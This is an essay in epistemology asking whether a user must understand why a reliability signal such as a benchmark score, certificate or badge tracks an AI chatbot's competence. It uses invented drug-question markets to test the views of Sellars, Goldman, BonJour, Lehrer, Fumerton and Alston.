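# Must a user understand why a reliability signal works to be justified in trusting an AI?

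## What the question asks

People who consult an AI system often cannot check its answers themselves, so they rely on *reliability signals*, visible marks that they take to show that a source is competent. Examples include a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a credential, a certificate, and the confidence figure attached to an output. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long disputed how much a person must grasp about her sources before she is justified in believing them. For the user of an AI system, the dispute concerns the link between the signal and the system's competence. It may be enough that the link exists, or she may also need to have reason to believe it exists, use it in her reasoning, or understand why it holds.

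Suppose a layperson asks a medical chatbot whether she can take two drugs together. She has seen a high benchmark score and a certificate from a testing body on the chatbot's product page. The chatbot correctly answers that the combination is safe, and she believes it.

She may believe both that the drug combination is safe and that the chatbot is reliable on questions of this sort. She can hold the first belief without the second, and one can be true while the other is false, since an unreliable system is sometimes right and a reliable one sometimes wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which examines when a patient or another affected person can reasonably accept the output of a human working with an AI system. They treat reliability as a property of a process that people run many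 times, and a good past record as one of several indicators of it. Such a record summarises cases in which somebody already had the right answer, and it does not establish whether the next output is true.

### What a certificate shows

A signal *tracks* competence when competent sources are much more likely to carry it than incompetent ones. Some invented numbers show what hangs on this. Of 100 medical chatbots on the market, 30 are competent. A strict testing body certifies 90% of the competent systems and 20% of the incompetent ones, so that 27 competent and 14 incompetent systems carry its certificate. The probability that a certified system is competent is then

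P(competent | certified) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%.

Now let the testing body be lax, so that 60% of the incompetent systems pass as well. The certified group grows to 69, of which 27 are competent as before, and the probability falls to 0.27/0.69, about 39%. The certificate looks the same to the user in both markets. It has the same seal and the same wording, and the product page does not give the rate at which bad systems pass. (Benchmark scores can fail to track competence too, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data.)

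Whether the lax certificate counts as evidence depends on what it takes for evidence to support a claim. *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) sets out two probabilistic accounts. On the weaker account, evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all. Both certificates pass, because both raise the probability of competence above the 30% for a chatbot picked at random. On the stronger account, evidence supports *believing* a claim only if it brings the probability above some threshold. With the threshold at one half, which is low for a question about drugs, the strict certificate passes and the lax one fails, so calling a certificate "some evidence" does little to defend it.

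A signal can also track competence well when most of the systems it certifies are incompetent. If only 5 of the 100 systems on the market were competent, the strict body's two pass rates could stay the same, but it would certify 4.5 competent systems and 19 incompetent ones on average. A certified system would then have about a 19% chance of being competent.

How likely the user's belief about the drugs is to be true also depends on how accurate the systems are. Suppose competent systems get 95% of drug-combination questions right and incompetent ones 60% (invented figures again), and that the certificate makes no further difference to accuracy. A certified system's answer is then correct about 83% of the time in the strict market and 74% in the lax one, compared with roughly 70% for a system picked at random. So in the lax market, the user is probably right about the drugs even though her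 chatbot is probably incompetent.

### Five demands

Her belief that the combination is safe might have to meet any of these demands in order to be justified:

1. *Tracking.* The signal tracks competence in fact.
2. *No defeater.* The user has no defeater, that is, no reason that removes the justification her belief would otherwise have.
3. *The justified-link requirement.* She has justification for believing that the signal tracks competence, whether or not she reasons from it.
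4. *The explicit-inference requirement.* She believes that the signal tracks competence and uses that belief as a premise.
5. *The understanding requirement.* She grasps why the signal tracks competence, and not only that it does.

The requirements rise in strength only if each includes the ones before it. Otherwise, a user could meet the justified-link requirement without meeting the tracking requirement. For example, she may have excellent reasons to believe that a certificate tracks competence when, unknown to her, the testing body became corrupt last month.

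A user in the strict market gets tracking without having to do anything. Suppose she read yesterday, in a newspaper she trusts, that the testing body sells its certificates. The story is false, but she has no reason to doubt it, and she still believes the chatbot. Most philosophers would say that she is no longer justified. Beddor discusses a stock example in which a museum visitor sees a red sculpture and then hears from a member of staff that it is a white one under hidden red lights. The visitor loses her justification even if the staff member is mistaken. Justification based on a label can be lost too. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), a coffee drinker reaches for a bowl labelled "sugar" and tastes salt. The newspaper story is an *undercutting* defeater, because it gives the user reason to doubt that the certificate indicates competence. A pharmacist's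 warning that the two drugs interact would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the chatbot's answer is false.

Without the newspaper story she has no defeater, but she may still have no reason to trust the seal. Perhaps she has never heard of the testing body, doesn't know whether seals like this one mean anything, and simply believes the output of certified products. In that case she fails the justified-link requirement. Her position is close to that of the clairvoyant Laurence BonJour imagined in 1980, whose hunches are reliable although he has no evidence for or against his power.

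Suppose the user does have the missing evidence, because two years ago she read an independent audit which found that chatbots with this certificate did far better on drug questions than chatbots without it. She now has justification for believing in the link. But when she sees the seal and believes the chatbot's answer, she does not think of the audit, and it plays no part in her belief. Epistemologists distinguish having a justification for a claim (propositional justification) from holding a belief *because of* that justification (doxastic justification). In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a woman sees a blue jay in her back yard and so has good grounds to believe that there is an animal there, but if she believes it because a notorious liar told her, her belief is not justified. The user needs only grounds for believing in the link to meet the justified-link requirement,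 but she must hold that belief and reason from it to meet the explicit-inference requirement.

She can reason that systems with this certificate are mostly competent and that this system has it, so this system is probably competent and its answer is probably true. This reasoning satisfies the explicit-inference requirement if the first premise is justified, and the audit justifies it. *Intellectualism* here is the view that justified trust requires an inference of this kind, from reasons the user grasps to the reliability of the source. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the related claim that a belief can amount to knowledge "only through backing of reasons adduced as premises".

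She knows the audit's result but nothing about the test, so she has no idea why the certificate goes to the right systems. If the developer replaced the model, or if her question were about a child's dose, she could not judge whether the certificate was still a good guide. A user who meets the understanding requirement could at least begin to judge. Such a user might know, for example, that the testers write fresh questions, keep them from the developers and have pharmacists mark the answers, so that a system that often gets drug interactions wrong would have little chance of passing.

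The understanding requirement asks the user to understand the test, not to learn pharmacology or look inside the chatbot. *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes a stricter view, on which the justification for believing an algorithm's output depends entirely on some survey of its inner workings. Understanding the test also differs from understanding the answer. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* contrasts two ways of accepting that transfinite numbers exist: a person can defer to the reliability of the proof or follow its steps. The paper ranks following the steps higher, but it accepts that people must take a great deal on trust and asks them to reflect on how reliable it is. A user who understands the test still defers about the drugs, but she understands why deferring is sensible. She understands less than someone who follows a proof, but more than someone who only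 accepts its result.

### Internalism, externalism and process reliabilism

Two users with the same memories and experiences read the same answer on the same product page. One lives in the strict market and the other in the lax one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists about justification hold that the same things are justified for any two thinkers who are alike internally, and externalists deny this. An internalist must therefore say that both users are justified or that neither is. An externalist can say that only the user in the strict market is justified, because of a pass rate that neither user has seen.

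Philosophers disagree about what counts as internal. Most often it means whatever the thinker can reach by reflection. The modest version requires only that she have this access to her grounds, while the stronger version requires that she also have access to whether those grounds are adequate. The user who knows nothing about the testing body satisfies the modest version because she can see the seal. Only the stronger version pushes her toward needing a justified belief about the seal's worth as evidence. Being an internalist therefore doesn't by itself settle which of the five demands to impose.

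The best-known externalist theory is *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979) gave the classic statement of the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* He did not assume that someone with a justified belief knows it is justified, can state the justification, or even has anything that could be called one. He held that justification depends on how the belief was caused, so careful looking is better than wishful thinking because it leads to the truth more often. He also required that nothing defeat the belief. In the drug case, his account comes close to the first two demands, though reliability and tracking are not quite the same. If nearly every chatbot on the market were competent, users who relied on a randomly assigned certificate would mostly be right, even though the certificate would not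 track competence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says that a process justifies beliefs only if well over half of those it produces are true. It otherwise leaves the threshold vague, just as the ordinary notion of justification is vague. The invented figures of 83% and 74% are both above one half, but the theory leaves open whether either is high enough for a decision about medicine. Reliabilists also face the *generality problem*, which Beddor discusses at length. Every belief results from many processes at once. The user has believed a chatbot, believed a certified chatbot, and believed a certified chatbot about drug combinations. Each description may have a different success rate, and reliabilists need a principled way to choose among them.

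Process reliabilism also applies to users who reason explicitly. Goldman has one principle for beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs and another for beliefs that do. A belief that rests on others is justified only if those beliefs are already justified and the reasoning is of a kind that usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Reliabilism does not require a user to argue from the premise that certified systems are competent, but if she does, her conclusion is justified only if that premise is.

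### Justification, knowledge and blame

The five demands are requirements for justification, which differs from both knowledge and freedom from blame. A belief must be true to count as knowledge, but most philosophers allow that a justified belief can be false. On that view, a user in the strict market who gets one of the wrong answers can be justified in believing it.

A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. In a well-known later example, a driver named Henry looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades that he could not tell from real barns. He believes truly and with good reason that he is looking at a barn, but he could so easily have been wrong that many philosophers deny he knows it. Similarly, a user might happen on the one genuine certificate in an app store full of forgeries. Not knowing about the forgeries does not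 make her unreasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters in the believer's own mind, which take away justification, from facts she is unaware of, which can block knowledge but leave justification in place. Some philosophers think such a fact blocks knowledge when evidence for it is close at hand, such as an unopened notice in the user's inbox that the certificate has been withdrawn.

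The word "tracking" has a different meaning in theories of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false. His condition relates one belief to one fact, whereas a reliability signal tracks competence across a population of systems. A certificate may therefore track competence very well even when a user who relies on it would have believed a particular answer just as readily had it been wrong.

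Whether a user is justified is also a different question from whether she is to blame. Beddor gives the example of a driver who has no reason to suspect that his speedometer has just broken. It reads 59 miles per hour when he is doing 61, and the limit is 60, so he has broken the rule but has a good excuse. Some externalists describe deceived believers in the same way, and they can say that the user in the lax market has an unjustified belief but should not be blamed for it. Beddor has two doubts about this reply. A thoroughly deceived person still seems, in some sense, to believe as she should, since neither disbelief nor suspending judgment looks any better from her perspective. The reply also assumes that people who call her justified are confusing justification with blamelessness, and he sees little independent evidence that they are. An internalist would add that the twin in the strict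 market did nothing more to earn her justification. The externalist can agree but answer that the twin's belief still came from a better source.

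## 1956 to the 1980s: must a knower recognise her own reliability?

The debate over whether a believer must recognise her own reliability began with perception. Someone who looks at a lime and says "this is green" is in one respect like a measuring instrument, because anyone who knows how reliable her colour reports are can learn from them. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1956) held that for her report to express knowledge, she must also know that her reports are reliable signs of green things.

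### Sellars's recognition requirement

Sellars opposed the traditional empiricist view that people can know what they observe without knowing anything else, and that all other knowledge of the world rests on these observations. He first considered a simple alternative, in which a report of "this is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker has acquired a tendency to make it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. He compared this to the "thermometer view" that H. H. Price had criticised, and rejected it as it stood.

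Sellars argued that a report expresses knowledge only if it has authority and the speaker recognises that authority. The simple account can explain the authority, because other people can infer from the report that something green is there. But to recognise it, the speaker must be able to draw the same inference herself, which requires the concept of green, the concept of making such a report, and some idea of which conditions are standard for judging colours. Sellars required this because he thought that saying someone knows something places her state of mind in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and are able to justify it, rather than describing that state. On this view, a thermometer's reading does not express knowledge, because the thermometer cannot justify it.

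Sellars thought that knowledge could presuppose other knowledge without being inferred from it, so the speaker need not *infer* that the lime is green. But she must know that her reports are reliable, which makes his requirement stronger than the justified-link requirement and weaker than the explicit-inference requirement. For certificates, the chatbot user who read an audit two years ago would meet his requirement even if she does not think of the audit when she sees the seal, provided she could still cite it. The user who has never heard of the testing body would not meet it.

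Critics see a regress here, and Sellars stated it himself. To know today that the lime is green, the speaker must know that her colour reports are reliable. She could have learned this only from earlier occasions when she observed green things and reported them correctly. But if those observations were knowledge, she must already have known that her reports were reliable, and so on back, so nobody could ever make a first observation. Sellars replied that she must know *now* that the earlier reports matched green things, but need not have known it *then*. A child can spend years saying "green" in front of green things out of trained habit, before those reports express any knowledge, and later remember those occasions and use them as evidence.

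This stops the regress from running back in time, but it is less clear whether it settles what the speaker needs now. Her memory of those occasions is also a source, so by the same reasoning she would have to know that it is reliable, and she could hardly check that without observing things. Sellars seems to have accepted this mutual dependence. He wrote that other empirical claims rest on observation reports in one respect, while the reports rest on them in another, and that science is rational because it can question any claim, though not all of them at once. That won't satisfy a critic who wants one established before the other. Sellars's view also implies that the child who reliably says "green" doesn't yet know that anything is green.

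### Armstrong's thermometer and Goldman's available processes

David Armstrong, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), used the thermometer as a model of knowledge. Laws of nature connect a good thermometer's reading with the temperature. He proposed that a belief not based on inference is knowledge when the same kind of law-like connection holds between the believing and the fact, so that if the person believes it, it must be true. She need not know about the connection, so no regress starts. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, notes that for Armstrong it does not matter how the connection came about, but that requiring such a connection is very demanding. No certificate in the invented drug markets would meet this requirement, since even in the strict market about one certified answer in six is wrong.

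Goldman's 1979 theory concerned justification, which comes in degrees, and required only that a belief be formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing she saw one than someone who glimpses it from far away, because long, close looks are wrong less often. Goldman disagreed with Sellars in holding that a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten her evidence and can no longer defend it. On his account, a user who once studied the audit carefully and now remembers only that this certificate is a good one can still be justified, even though she can no longer cite her evidence.

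Goldman used the case of Jones to show, however, that reliability alone is not sufficient for justification. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, who tell him falsely that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed pseudo-memories of that period. His memories are in fact genuine, and he goes on believing them. A reliable process produced these beliefs, yet he does not seem justified in holding them. One remedy would be to require that Jones also be justified in believing that his belief has a reliable source. This is the justified-link requirement applied to a person's own mind. Goldman rejected it because he wanted to define justification without using the concept itself. His objection applies to the requirement only as part of a definition and leaves open whether the requirement is true.

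He then considered a version without that flaw, in which the believer must hold a *reliably formed* belief that his first belief has a reliable source. He objected that this would leave animals and young children, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, with no justified beliefs. He also saw no reason why a reliable origin should be enough for the second belief if it was supposedly not enough for the first.

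Under the condition Goldman adopted, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process and no other reliable process available to the believer would have led him not to hold it. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought about what his parents told him, and would then have given up the memories. Goldman admitted that "available" is vague, but he had in mind such things as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. He did not in general require gathering new evidence. So a user who trusts a seal while ignoring an exposé she remembers reading is unjustified, but one who could have found the exposé by searching for it may still be justified.

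### Norman and Mr Truetemp

BonJour attacked these theories in 1980 and developed the attack in a 1985 book. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, sets out BonJour's sequence of clairvoyants, each of whom has a reliable power that leads them to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Samantha believes this despite evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and has never managed to. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. An externalist can agree that these three are unjustified, because each has a defeater.

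Norman has none. He is a completely reliable clairvoyant who possesses no evidence for or against his having the power, or for or against such a power being possible. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he has no other evidence about it either way. BonJour denied that he is justified. His argument can take this form:

1. Norman's belief comes from a reliable power, and he has no defeater.
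2. He has no reason to think that it comes from a reliable power, or that it is likely to be true for any other reason.
3. If a believer is unaware of any connection between her belief and the truth, then from her point of view it is an accident that the belief is true.
4. Nobody is justified in holding a belief whose truth is an accident from her own point of view.
5. So Norman is not justified.

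The externalist accepts the description of Norman, so she must reject step 3 or step 4. BonJour granted that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could learn the President's whereabouts from him, much as one reads the temperature from a thermometer. Norman cannot use himself in this way, because the connection is "entirely outside his ken". To support this, BonJour supposed that Norman also believes, on ordinary grounds, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and must bet on one of the two beliefs. BonJour thought it rational to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even though the clairvoyant power never fails.

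Keith Lehrer told a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a Mr Truetemp without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature accurately and gives him correct thoughts about it. Mr Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from and has never checked one against a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denied that Mr Truetemp knows this. As Mattey explains, Lehrer distinguished possessing correct information from knowing that the information is correct, and Mr Truetemp has only the information. Lehrer's case concerns only knowledge, while Norman's also concerns justification, but in both the believer is unaware of what makes his belief reliable.

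Step 3 is open to dispute. BonJour wrote of Norman that from his subjective perspective "it is an accident that the belief is true". *The Subject’s Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why it Fails* argues that this invites readers to imagine that the belief seems to Norman to be an unfounded hunch. A belief that seems like a hunch is different from one whose source the believer has never considered. If Norman's belief seems like a hunch to him, he has some reason to distrust it, and the case no longer tests whether reliability is enough when there are no defeaters.

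Many people don't know where some of their beliefs come from, and this is often harmless. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, gives the example of posture. Most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, and most know nothing of the receptors in muscles and joints that make this possible. Some even believe there are only five senses, which would rule this one out. Fogelin concludes that they are not irrational, and that people have no general duty to reflect critically on where their beliefs come from. The example counts less against the justified-link requirement than against that duty, because anyone who has looked down at her legs has found, thousands of times, that they were where she thought. She has evidence of a good record, which Norman lacks, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism.

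### A user who trusts a badge

The matching AI user believes whatever a system tells her if its product page carries a blue badge. She doesn't know who awards the badge and has never seen it mentioned elsewhere. She has no evidence either way about whether badges on AI products mean anything, and just likes this one. The badge is in fact a very good sign of competence. In a market where 30 of 100 systems are competent, as before, it goes to 95% of the competent ones and 5% of the rest (again invented figures). A system with the badge is then competent about 89% of the time, and if systems are as accurate as in the earlier drug example, about 91% of the answers she believes are true.

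Unlike Norman, she can point to the badge, but she can't say why it should matter. Another user has come to trust, in the same way, a green badge that any developer can download free. The two would describe their habits in the same words, and neither has any reason to think her own badge is more reliable than the other's. On BonJour's premise, it is an accident from the first user's point of view that she is usually right.

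An externalist can grant that she settled on the blue badge rather than the green one by accident, but hold that it is no accident that systems with the blue badge are usually right, because somebody tests them. People are also lucky to have good eyesight, yet nobody concludes that their beliefs about what they see are true by luck. Goldman later added a condition on how people acquire their methods, which is one way to count her lucky start against her. Without some such condition, the comparison with eyesight favours the badge user.

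But in 1979 Goldman had discussed a process very like hers. Suppose that the Pope is infallible and that someone infers that a claim is true whenever the Pope asserts it. The process never fails, yet Goldman thought people would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He suggested that the relevant processes must be able to start from beliefs or other states with any content, which rules out one that starts only from beliefs about what the Pope has said. If "believe what blue-badged systems say" is also too narrow, the user's process might be "believe what carries a mark one likes", which will often go wrong in a market full of worthless marks. Goldman could then agree with BonJour that her belief is unjustified. But the restriction would apply equally to someone who trusts one good almanac without reasons for doing so, which pushes reliabilists toward asking for such reasons.

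### Testing the externalist replies

One reply, from Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, is that Norman has a defeater. Goldman argued that it is hard to imagine Norman with no relevant evidence. If he had such a power, he would surely have noticed signs of it by now, and since he has not, he ought to conclude that he lacks it. This is persuasive if Norman resembles an actual adult, but BonJour can stipulate a stranger Norman, such as one whose power began this morning.

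It is also persuasive about most actual users of AI systems. An adult who has shopped online knows that companies invent flattering logos, so she has reason to doubt an unfamiliar badge. To overcome that doubt, she needs some reason to think this badge is different. An externalist who agrees keeps his theory but accepts something close to the justified-link requirement for ordinary adults. Only a child, or someone else without that experience, could be justified in trusting the badge blindly.

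Hauptli reports a further objection by BonJour to Goldman's condition about available processes. Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly by sound research. He also has a crystal ball which, unknown to him, usually answers such questions correctly, though this time it would have given a wrong answer. If Cecil had consulted it, he would have dropped his true belief, so the condition seems to make him unjustified, which is absurd. Goldman's own gloss on "available" helps answer the objection. On this reading, an available process counts against a belief only if it draws on what is already in the believer's mind, and consulting a crystal ball looks like gathering new evidence.

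Other externalists reply that Norman's process is not of an approved kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *approved-list reliabilism*, which Goldman proposed in 1992 to explain how people judge whether beliefs are justified. People first form opinions about which processes are reliable, then judge particular beliefs by comparing the processes behind them with this mental list. Clairvoyance resembles the extra-sensory powers that most people distrust, so they call Norman unjustified even though his power works in the story. This plausibly explains why readers react as they do, but it doesn't show that they are right. They may approve of the badge user if told that "she relies on an independent test" but not if told that "she believes anything with a blue logo on it". If newspapers made the badge famous, people might begin to call her justified even though nothing in her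 mind or her chatbot had changed.

Jack Lyons instead restricts which reliable processes can justify a belief without inference. They must belong to what he calls *primal systems*, which develop from a combination of learning and innate constraints and whose results do not come from reasoning that the thinker can introspect. Vision is a standard example. Lyons thinks readers imagine that Norman acquired his power recently, through radioactive waste or a neurosurgical prank, which would exclude it. Mr Truetemp's device would fail for the same reason. The badge user's habit is probably not a primal system either, so her belief would need support from other beliefs. This reply would not satisfy BonJour, because Lyons's restriction might count the beliefs of a Norman who had been clairvoyant from birth as justified, even though he would be just as ignorant of the connection.

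An externalist may also concede that Norman is unreasonable but deny that this makes him unjustified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "justification" suggests having good reasons, or even giving them, but it can also mean whatever ties a belief closely enough to the truth. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's objections rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, rejects the assumption that a believer's perspective is easy to separate from her psychological processes. This is relevant to cases like Norman's, in which BonJour assesses the believer's perspective separately from the process behind the belief.

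BonJour anticipated this kind of retreat. He wrote that if externalists do not mean that Norman is justified in the traditional sense, his examples are no objection to them, but they have then set the traditional problem aside without solving it. The retreat would also leave the badge user's problem unsolved. Her doctor, who has read the badge's test results, could sensibly take her word about drugs. She has no such grounds for taking the chatbot's word, and when she reads its answer, the question she faces is whether it is reasonable for her to believe it.

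### The deceived user

Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen (1983), and Cohen alone (1984), described a case that Sosa (1991) considers in a sense the mirror image of Norman's. A demon gives people experiences and thoughts exactly like ours while making nearly all their beliefs about their surroundings false. Their perception is unreliable, so simple process reliabilism implies that their perceptual beliefs are unjustified. But they respond to their experience just as we do, and in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* Sosa finds it very implausible to call us justified and them not.

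In the matching case, a careful user sees a certificate on a medical chatbot's page, looks up the testing body, reads how it runs its tests and finds an independent audit that confirms the results. Forgers made all of it, including the website and the audit, and the chatbot is incompetent. She has justification for believing that the certificate tracks competence, and she reasons from that belief, but it is false.

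A reliabilist can call the user justified even if a single forged certificate fools her, because careful checking is usually a reliable way to judge a certificate. Her case matches the demon case only if nearly all the certificates she could come across are forgeries too good for any user to detect. Careful checking will then mislead her most of the time, though it might still work well for users elsewhere. The reliabilist must therefore decide whether her process is checking certificates in general or checking them where she lives.

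Reliabilists have several ways to call the demon's victims justified. Goldman suggested in 1979, while discussing a benevolent demon who makes wishful thinking come true, that a belief-forming process might have to be reliable in *our* world, or in surroundings that nobody has manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related proposal by Juan Comesaña. "She is justified" can mean that her process is reliable in the actual world or in the world she inhabits, and the demon's victim is justified only in the first sense. This distinction doesn't help the user among the forgeries, because she already inhabits the actual world. Goldman's appeal to unmanipulated surroundings fits her better, since forgers have arranged hers to mislead. But it would not help someone equally misled by an accidental fault, such as a scoring bug that nobody has noticed.

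Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification, as Sosa recounts. A belief is *strongly* justified if it comes from a process that leads to truth. It is *weakly* justified if it comes from an unreliable process that the believer does not think unreliable and has no available way of discovering to be unreliable. The deceived user is weakly justified. So is her neighbour, who glances at the same forged certificate and checks nothing, provided that no amount of checking would have exposed the forgery. But the careful user surely did better than her neighbour, partly because she had good reasons and reasoned soundly from them, and being unable to discover an error is no substitute for that. Sosa makes a similar complaint with stranger examples. In one, the victim believes that he sees a lump of black coal while his experience is of a white snowball, and he too could count as weakly justified.

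### What the verdicts cost

An externalist who makes justification depend on reliability alone must say that the badge user is justified and the deceived user is not, even though the badge user never asked about her source and the deceived user asked everything she could. His view also gives users little guidance, because only people who can already tell which signals track competence can follow the advice to trust those signals. But it lets him say that whatever justifies a belief also makes it likely to be true.

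The internalist reverses both verdicts and has to loosen the connection between justification and truth. If forgers took over a whole market, its careful users could all be justified even if most of their beliefs were false, so evidence that they were justified would not be evidence that they were getting good answers. The internalist also has to deal with the small child who knows that the lime is green. If he requires her to have reasons for trusting her eyes, she does not meet the requirement. If he exempts perception, he has to explain why being unaware of one's own reliability matters for Norman and not for her, and BonJour saw no good basis for the exemption.

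Approved-list reliabilism can give the verdicts most people find natural, that the badge user is not justified and the deceived user is. But these verdicts depend on which processes the judges *believe* to be reliable. If everyone mistakenly trusted a benchmark whose questions had leaked, the judges would keep calling its users justified until they learned of the leak.

A theory of justification could also require both a reliable source and a suitable perspective on it. Sosa remarks that we would want our beliefs to have both. Under this requirement, neither user is justified. The deceived user loses her justification because of a fraud she could not have detected, and the badge user lacks it even though about 91% of the answers she believes are true.

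## 1980 to 2006: must the link be a premise in the user's reasoning?

The user who trusts a blue badge has no reason to connect the badge with correct answers. The American philosopher Richard Fumerton made having such a reason a condition for every justified belief that rests on another belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out his *principle of inferential justification*. A person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if

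1. she is justified in believing E, and
2. she is justified in believing that E makes P probable.

Let E be "the system is certified" and P be "its answer is correct". Clause 1 requires the user to have justification for believing that the system is certified, which reading the product page will normally provide. Clause 2 requires her to have justification for believing that certification makes a correct answer probable. The user who once read an independent audit satisfies both clauses, while the user who has never heard of the testing body satisfies only clause 1.

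Clause 2 resembles the justified-link requirement, but on one reading a user can satisfy clause 2 without meeting that requirement. Suppose a user knows that nearly all medical chatbots are competent but has no idea whether certificates go to the better ones. She is justified in believing that a certified chatbot's answer is probably correct, but not that the certificate tracks competence. She satisfies clause 2 if "makes P probable" means only that P is probable given E, and fails it if the phrase means that E raises the probability of P. Neither clause requires her to use a belief about the link as a premise.

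### The fortune-teller's client

The usual argument for clause 2 is an example about palm reading. A fortune-teller's client learns that the "lifeline" on her friend Fred's palm is short and concludes that Fred will die soon. She is right about the line, but she has no reason to think that palm lines have anything to do with length of life, so her conclusion seems unjustified.

The only problem with her belief might be that palm lines do not predict anything. Huemer (2002), in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, takes this view and replaces clause 2 with the condition that E must *in fact* make P probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with a variation in which short lifelines really do go with short lives, but the believer still has no reason to think so. She seems no better justified than before. Similarly, someone who infers that Fred will die from the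 fact that he has swallowed hemlock seems unjustified if she has only a hunch that hemlock is poisonous.

In both cases, the believer has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the belief. Any ordinary adult has heard that palmistry is nonsense, so the client has a defeater even if palm lines do predict the future. The person with the hunch knows that most plants do not kill people. Huemer could therefore agree that both are unjustified and say that the defeaters are the reason. To rule that out, Fumerton would need a believer with no evidence either way. That believer would be in the same position as BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, and philosophers disagree about whether Norman is justified.

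Fumerton warns about such examples in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*, because people usually mention only the most interesting part of their evidence. A man who tells the police he has been robbed may cite a broken window and missing valuables, but he also relies on knowing that his friends don't break in to borrow things. Similarly, an astrologer does not infer that Susan will meet the love of her life from her birthday and the position of Jupiter alone. He also assumes that such facts are correlated with events in people's lives. His mistake may then be reasoning from an unjustified premise, which clause 1 already forbids.

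Fumerton thinks that trust in what people say has unstated premises too. Applied to the chatbot, his reconstruction would run:

1. A certified chatbot said that this combination of drugs is safe.
2. What certified chatbots say about drugs is usually true.
3. So this combination is safe.

Here the belief about the link is a premise, so it meets the explicit-inference requirement. The user need not think of it, because Fumerton allows that background beliefs can influence a conclusion without coming to mind.

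The reconstruction separates two connections that clause 2 does not distinguish. One is the *factual link* between certificates and correct answers, stated in the second line. The other is the *inferential step* from the two premises to the conclusion. The astrologer example shows at most that people need justification for believing in the factual link. Fumerton defends clause 2 for the inferential step by appealing to deduction. He thinks that someone who infers C from E without seeing that C follows lacks inferential knowledge of C, even when E does entail C. A student who has memorised a proof and understands every line, but cannot see why one line follows from the others, seems to be in this position.

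The principle may also not apply to every user. A user may glance at a page and believe the answer without forming the separate belief that the system is certified. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, argues that some apparently justified beliefs do not fit neatly into either inferential or non-inferential justification. If the user's belief is one of these, a principle about inference may not settle what she needs in order to be justified.

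### Alston's charge of level confusion

Alston (1980), in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, had argued against requirements like clause 2. He thought nearly everyone agreed that for one belief to justify another, the believer must be justified in holding the first belief, its content must support the second, and it must produce or sustain the second. Some philosophers added that she must be justified in believing that the first supports the second. Alston counted Armstrong among them, even though Armstrong required no such awareness for knowledge that does not rest on inference.

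Alston thought this extra condition too sophisticated. His dog knows a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain, yet it has no concept of evidence and so no beliefs about what supports what. An adult may have the concepts but still lack justification for such beliefs. Alston imagined a man who correctly assumes, without thinking about it, that his local newspaper is a reliable source of local news, and he doubted that this lack of justification stops the man from learning what has happened in town.

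Alston thought that so many people find the condition plausible because they confuse two levels. If the user asks whether she is *justified* in believing that the drugs are safe together, she can justifiably answer yes only if she has a reason to think that the certificate is good evidence. But her original belief was about the drugs, and Alston denied that it needs everything that a belief about its own justification needs. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, similarly distinguishes satisfying a condition for justification from ascertaining that one has satisfied it. Alston also warned against confusing being justified with *showing* that one is. A user who cannot answer her doctor's "How do you know?" has failed to show that she is justified, but she may still be justified.

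He used food as a comparison. Cardboard will not nourish someone who eats it, but it does not follow that real food nourishes her only if she can prove it isn't cardboard. An externalist would likewise say that a sound certificate can justify a user's trust even if she knows nothing about how the testers work.

The charge of confusion explains how someone could mistakenly accept clause 2, but it does not show that clause 2 is false. A defender can keep the levels apart and still hold that a belief about drugs needs a justified belief about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this reply and points back to the palm reader's conclusion, which is about how long Fred will live, not whether anyone is justified.

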